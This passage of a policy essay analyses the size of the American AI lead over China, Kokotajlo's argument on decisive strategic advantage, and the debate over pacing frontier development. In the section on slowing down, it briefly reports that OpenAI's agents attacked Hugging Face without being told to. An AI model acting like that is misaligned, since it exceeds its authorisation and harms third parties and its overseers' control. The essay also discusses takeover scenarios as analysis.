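The claim about outrunning offsets is partly true by definition, since an offset is whatever cancels the advantage. But it still implies that the same one-year lead could be decisive against a country with a few missiles at known sites and nearly useless against one with submarines at sea. It also implies that a sudden jump in AI progress would matter more than a steady lead of the same length, because the jump would shorten T while leaving R about the same. IAPS expects that if AI takes months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably have time to notice and respond.

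### Safe from attack and still outgrown

Nuclear weapons don't stop a rival from growing faster. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet have little ability to coerce it. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it well from coercion, but the country is still poor and has little say in how other countries trade or what technology they use. If the AI race is about that kind of influence, a self-reinforcing economic lead could decide it without the leader threatening anyone.

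A rich enough leader could also weaken the nuclear offset. If the leader must spend e dollars to neutralize each dollar the follower spends on its nuclear force, and both spend the same share of their income, the leader can afford to do so once its economy is more than e times as large as the follower's. At Pimpale's starting prices e is 10, so the United States, with 15 times Russia's economy, could already afford it in theory. It has not disarmed Russia, because its spending has not made it certain where Russia's submarines are. With an economy a hundred times as large as the follower's, a leader could buy far more sensors and interceptors, and the follower would find it harder to replace old submarines.

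To avoid being outgrown, the follower needs other ways to offset the lead, such as copying the leader's methods or spreading cheaper models faster. RAND adds resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from accidents and disruption caused by AI. It suggests that in some plausible scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the race to develop advanced AI pull ahead later. The leader would have to suffer serious AI failures that the follower avoids or survives better, and the follower can't count on that, although it can prepare for it.

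## Why the milestones imply leads of different sizes

The size of a country's AI lead can mean two things. The existing lead is how long before its rival the country reaches a milestone. The required lead is how far ahead it would have to be to gain something lasting from being first. Being first matters only if the existing lead is at least as long as the required one.

By this standard the American atomic monopoly was too short. It lasted about four years, but the arsenal took about six to pass the four hundred bombs that planners thought they needed, and even that many might not have been enough to coerce the Soviet Union.

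### Ahead in models and behind in use

Suppose two states, A and B, both want to use a new AI model throughout their economies and armed forces. A gets the model seven months before B. But A's ministries and firms are slow to change, so it needs five years to absorb the model, while B needs four.

| | State A | State B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model | January 2027 | August 2027 | 7 months |
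| Absorption time | 5 years | 4 years | |
| Uses the model throughout | January 2032 | August 2031 | minus 5 months |

A leads by seven months at the capability threshold and trails by five months in use. The lead in use equals the lead in models plus the difference in absorption times, as it did for armed forces alone:

L(use) = L(model) + a(B) − a(A) = 7 + 48 − 60 = −5 months

Both figures are correct, and a newspaper could report either as the size of A's lead. If B takes four years to absorb the models and A takes 15 percent longer, the delay of about seven months eliminates A's whole advantage in models.

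Small errors in the absorption times also change the result greatly. If each estimate could be off by 10 percent, A could be anywhere from almost six months ahead in use to almost 16 months behind. Nobody knows the American or Chinese absorption time to within 10 percent. Analysts can therefore estimate the American lead in models at four to nine months without knowing which country leads in use.

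Faster absorption would bring the two leads closer together. If both states absorbed models ten times as fast, A would need six months to absorb a model and B just under five, and A would lead in use by almost six months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes a similar assumption about military uses, claiming that a government can field a new capability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms in "weeks, not years".

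The claim is best supported for finding software flaws. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. The claim is harder to believe for targeting and swarms, which also need sensors, aircraft and trained crews. The Pentagon took almost nine months just to add two promised chatbots to a portal for unclassified work.

### Thirty years, divided by the speed of change

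Required leads are harder to estimate than existing ones, because nobody has yet gained a lasting advantage from leading in AI. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to derive a required lead from the Industrial Revolution. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI system could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, although many people took the forecast to mean that progress would be spread among many projects and none could dominate.

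In a later and clearer version, his argument has four main premises:

1. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have taken over the world.
2. If change runs s times as fast, the required lead shrinks to 30 ÷ s years. At 10 to 100 times the speed, that is 3 to 0.3 years.
3. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common in technology, so an AI project could have one.
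4. The leading project has a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for the few years that the transition lasts.

He supported the first premise mostly with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the whole world. The example ignores supplies. German tanks would soon have needed fuel and spare parts that the world of 1910 could hardly provide. But a 30-year lead in weapons was clearly worth a lot to a great power.

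If the second premise is right, the measured American lead in models of seven months would suffice only if change ran about 51 times as fast as in the industrial era. At ten times the speed, the United States would need a three-year lead. Kokotajlo overstated the value of a short lead when he equated six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. At the speeds he assumed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years.

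The fourth premise depends on secrecy. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country but failed because people smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could do better, since it would have fewer people to watch and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. Spying depends on human agents winning trust inside organizations, so he did not expect it to speed up 10 to 100 times along with research. He also thought investors or a government could support the company for several years, so it wouldn't have to sell its best technology.

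### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Commenters had attacked the fourth premise, but as far as he could tell, none had noticed this mistake.

Suppose two projects each gain ten ideas a year, and the leader has 30 secret ideas that the follower lacks. The follower needs three years to have as many ideas as the leader has now. Then progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, mostly through discoveries that anyone can use, and each project gains 100 ideas a year. If the leader still has 30 extra ideas, its lead is now 0.3 years, and it would need 300 extra ideas to stay three years ahead.

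Acceleration therefore shortens the existing lead as well as the required one. Before the speed-up, the leader was three years ahead and needed to be 30 years ahead. Afterwards it is 0.3 years ahead and needs to be three years ahead, so it still has a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

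How much the lead in time shrinks depends on how much of its progress the leader makes by itself. If both projects keep all their ideas secret, the lead in ideas grows and the lead in time stays the same, as happens when two AI laboratories gain the same speed-up one after the other. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time doesn't change. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public sources, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and causing most of their acceleration. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

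He still thought a decisive strategic advantage was possible. He gave up only his expectation that the leader would easily stay ahead, and kept his premises about how large a lead is required and how common such leads are. He thought one company would probably gain the advantage if it did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He also said he was confused, because his model made takeovers look unlikely but history seemed to him full of rapid ones.

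Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually be able to win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might take over its government without fighting, through lobbying and activism. By then he was more interested in points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome, than in the moment when somebody could conquer the world.

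The 30 percent condition is useful for judging present AI companies. More of a company's progress comes from private sources when it uses unreleased models to help train its next one. Rivals share in that progress when they learn from the company's products, hire its staff or read its papers. METR's data on Anthropic show that unreleased models can matter a great deal, but nobody has estimated what share of all relevant research one company does.

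### Work that does not speed up with research

Kokotajlo's correction does not address a problem with the second premise. Dividing 30 years by ten assumes that everything that turned an industrial lead into power becomes ten times faster. Research might, but governments also have to build factories, train soldiers, pass budgets and persuade allies, which may not speed up as much.

Amdahl's law, which limits how much a laboratory gains from automating part of its work, applies here too. If a share f of the 30 years speeds up by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before,

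L(required) = 30 × (1 − f + f/s) years

| Share of the process that speeds up | Required lead at 10 times the speed | Required lead at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 90% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15.2 years |

If a tenth of the process keeps its old pace, the required lead can never fall below three years, however fast research becomes. The formula treats the steps as a single sequence, so it overstates the delay if a country can build factories while its laboratories are still working. But some steps have to wait for others. For example, crews can't train on a weapon before it exists.

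Politics may be the slowest part. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. If a legislature takes two years to approve a new force, a laboratory that cuts software development from two years to two months shortens the whole project by less than half.

Slow institutions can also help the leader, because each month the follower takes to respond shortens the lead needed. The leader also benefits if espionage does not speed up, because it can then make more discoveries before its rivals steal them. When a commenter on Kokotajlo's review raised the point about espionage, Kokotajlo agreed that it would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinking of the lead. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI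 than in the past.

The leader needs a longer lead when it must do slow work to get a usable weapon, and a shorter one when the follower must do slow work to get a defense. An attack on unpatched software can take the leader very little slow work, while the follower may have to update thousands of old machines to defend against it. A disarming strike on submarines requires years of construction first, which gives the follower time to respond.

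### How far American laboratories can slow down

In September 2026 the size of the American lead became central to an argument over whether to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

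Amodei also said that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

Under Amodei's rule, a seven-month lead allows American companies seven months of delay, however they spread it. If they progress at half of China's pace, China catches up after 14 months, and at three-quarters of its pace, after 28 months. In both cases American safety researchers gain seven months, which is well short of a year or two.

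This explains why Amodei wants to both slow American companies and widen their lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China and stronger protection against model theft and distillation. Four months earlier, Anthropic's policy paper suggested that such measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be just long enough for a slowdown of a year or two.

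The calculation assumes that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed down. But Chinese laboratories probably move faster because they can copy American models and methods, so they would slow down too if they had less to copy. If they fell to three-quarters of their old pace while American companies worked at half of theirs, a seven-month lead would last 28 months instead of 14.

President Trump rejected slowing down, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration had already restricted China's access to chips, partly because of the same belief that the first country to achieve AGI would gain irreversible dominance. If that is true, any delay that lets China get there first is unacceptable, and a longer lead is always better.

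Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the research organisation GovAI, answered Amodei by asking how large the lead must be. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable slowing down. She asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?", but nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development, since there will always be some reason to think the lead is too small.

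Anthropic did publish a figure of 12 to 24 months, but that is the lead it thinks policy could secure, not necessarily the lead that would be enough. Qian's question also brings out a tension in Amodei's position. He wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down, but every month of slowing down shrinks the lead. A 12-month delay would reduce a 24-month lead to 12 months, and nobody can tell whether that margin is comfortable or dangerous without knowing how large a lead is required.

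Qian also argues that Americans underestimate their lead because they count Chinese strengths that have little to do with frontier models. She examines several of these:

- Talent. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.
- Electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips.
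- Data. Laboratories in both countries train on much the same internet, where only about 1.1 percent of the content is in Chinese. More recent gains come from specialized training after that stage, for which China's data industry is less developed.

For each strength, Qian asks whether it could change frontier progress while American companies are slowing down, and answers that it matters little. This is a good answer to someone who thinks China is about to build better models, but it doesn't address worries about Chinese factories or the spread of Chinese AI abroad, which could give China power even if its models stayed seven months behind. Qian counts wide use of AI in China among the strengths that people wrongly bring into the debate over slowing down, and she is right if the debate is only about who builds the best model.

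### A lead in chips measured in years

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei has the wrong lead in mind, and that the United States' real advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power. China would need a little over three years to reach the present American level if its stock of chips doubled every year, or two years if it tripled every year. A country can thus be seven months ahead in models and two or three years ahead in chips.

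Parrack proposes to limit the computing power that companies spend on research while they continue to deploy AI. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, with research speed growing roughly with the square root of computing power. The American lab could therefore match its rival's pace with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much computing power for research as its rival, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, and it would still have more than 40 percent of its chips left.

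He adds that slowing down might reduce overall speed only a little, because accidents also cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Laboratories could also use the time to protect their models from theft. He considers the American lead unreliable without that protection.

If Parrack is right, American companies can slow down for longer than seven months without becoming weaker overall, since the country could still run about nine times as much AI as China. But the advantage in chips depends on export controls that China has often evaded, and the extra chips add to American power only if firms and armed forces can make use of the AI that runs on them. More chips would also be a poor substitute for a better model if China's could do something that no number of weaker models could do.

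### One race or several

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what it means to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. It also asks why people treat models as decisive while giving less attention to manufacturing, energy, education and alliances. Some writers conclude that there is no single race. Polyakova sees the United States ahead in capability and capital, China in cost and industrial capacity, and Ukraine in battlefield use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says China pursues other lines of progress partly because its industry is constrained and partly because of government policy.

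Webster (2026), in *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, defines an American lead more exactly, as the set of tasks that a skilled user can do with an American AI product but not with a Chinese one. By the same definition, China also has a lead, at least for users who need a powerful model that they can run on their own computers without the developer's permission. Hugging Face was such a user when it used a Chinese model to clean up after OpenAI's agents. Both countries can therefore lead at the same time, and neither lead can be measured in months.

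The main alternative is that progress on one milestone drives progress on the others. Anthropic's policy paper divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first because better models also drive adoption and distribution. But it says China could make up for having less intelligent models if they are almost as good and it spreads them faster through its economy and security services and sells them cheaply abroad. It also says "race" is the wrong word because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good.

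The rule for the lead in use gives a way to choose between these views. If both countries absorb models at about the same speed, the one with the better model leads at every other milestone by about the same length of time, so the lead in models determines the other leads. If their absorption times differ by more than the lead in models, that lead is a poor guide to who gains power from AI.

Model quality does seem to determine who leads in finding software flaws, where the Firefox developers got results almost as soon as they had access to a better model. It doesn't determine who leads on the battlefield, where Ukraine moved fastest without a frontier model of its own, or in the number of people using AI, where China is ahead. The evidence of 2026 therefore fits the view that there are several races better than the view that there is one. But the races affect each other. Revenue from customers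 pays for chips, chips speed up research, and better models bring in customers.

Two changes would make the single-race view more convincing. AI systems might become able to install themselves in firms and armies, which would shorten absorption times and narrow the gaps between them. Research automation might also start to compound, putting the country with the best models so far ahead that slower absorption would hardly matter. Either change might happen within a few years, though neither clearly has yet.

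### Attack, economic dominance and loss of influence

How large a lead has to be also depends on what the follower is afraid of.

| Danger | Most relevant milestone | Required lead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on weakly defended networks | Capability threshold | Weeks or months, until the follower repairs its software |
| Attack on a survivable nuclear force | Military integration | Years, and perhaps no lead is enough |
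| Economic dominance | Deployment | No fixed length, because the gap has to keep growing |
| Loss of influence abroad | Deployment in other countries | Long enough that cheaper rival models can't do the same jobs |

An attacker needs to stay ahead only until it has done the damage. Seven months could be plenty of time for a campaign against hospitals and small companies, but far too little for a disarming strike that required new satellites and interceptors. If attack is the danger, a government deciding how far to slow down should give more weight to how quickly its own defenders can respond than to its position in a ranking of models.

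RAND's simulations suggested that the length of the lead may hardly matter for economic dominance. If leads reinforce themselves, a country that slows down until its rival overtakes it could lose decades of growth, so Amodei's limit would be vital. If leads fade, the country would lose very little from the same delay, and the limit would be almost irrelevant.

Loss of influence is a danger even if China never attacks anyone or overtakes the American economy. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, said he was concerned that China could dominate the chips, models and services that other countries build their AI on. Those countries would then be using models shaped by the Chinese Communist Party's values.

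Price can matter more than quality. Polyakova reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash performs close to Anthropic's best coding model and charges about 28 cents for output that costs $25 elsewhere, almost 90 times as much. If a ministry in a third country needs to translate documents and a cheap Chinese model does that well enough, an American lead in advanced mathematics doesn't matter to it. American companies keep their advantage only on jobs that the cheaper models can't do yet, and with a seven-month lead, that advantage lasts about seven months for each new job.

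Anthropic's policy paper points out that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier models, so buyers clearly still care about quality. Some customers also stay with a supplier after a cheaper one appears because switching is expensive, so a short lead could have lasting effects on what they buy. But a government that insists on running its AI on its own computers, without a foreign company's permission, can't use a closed American model, however far ahead that model is.
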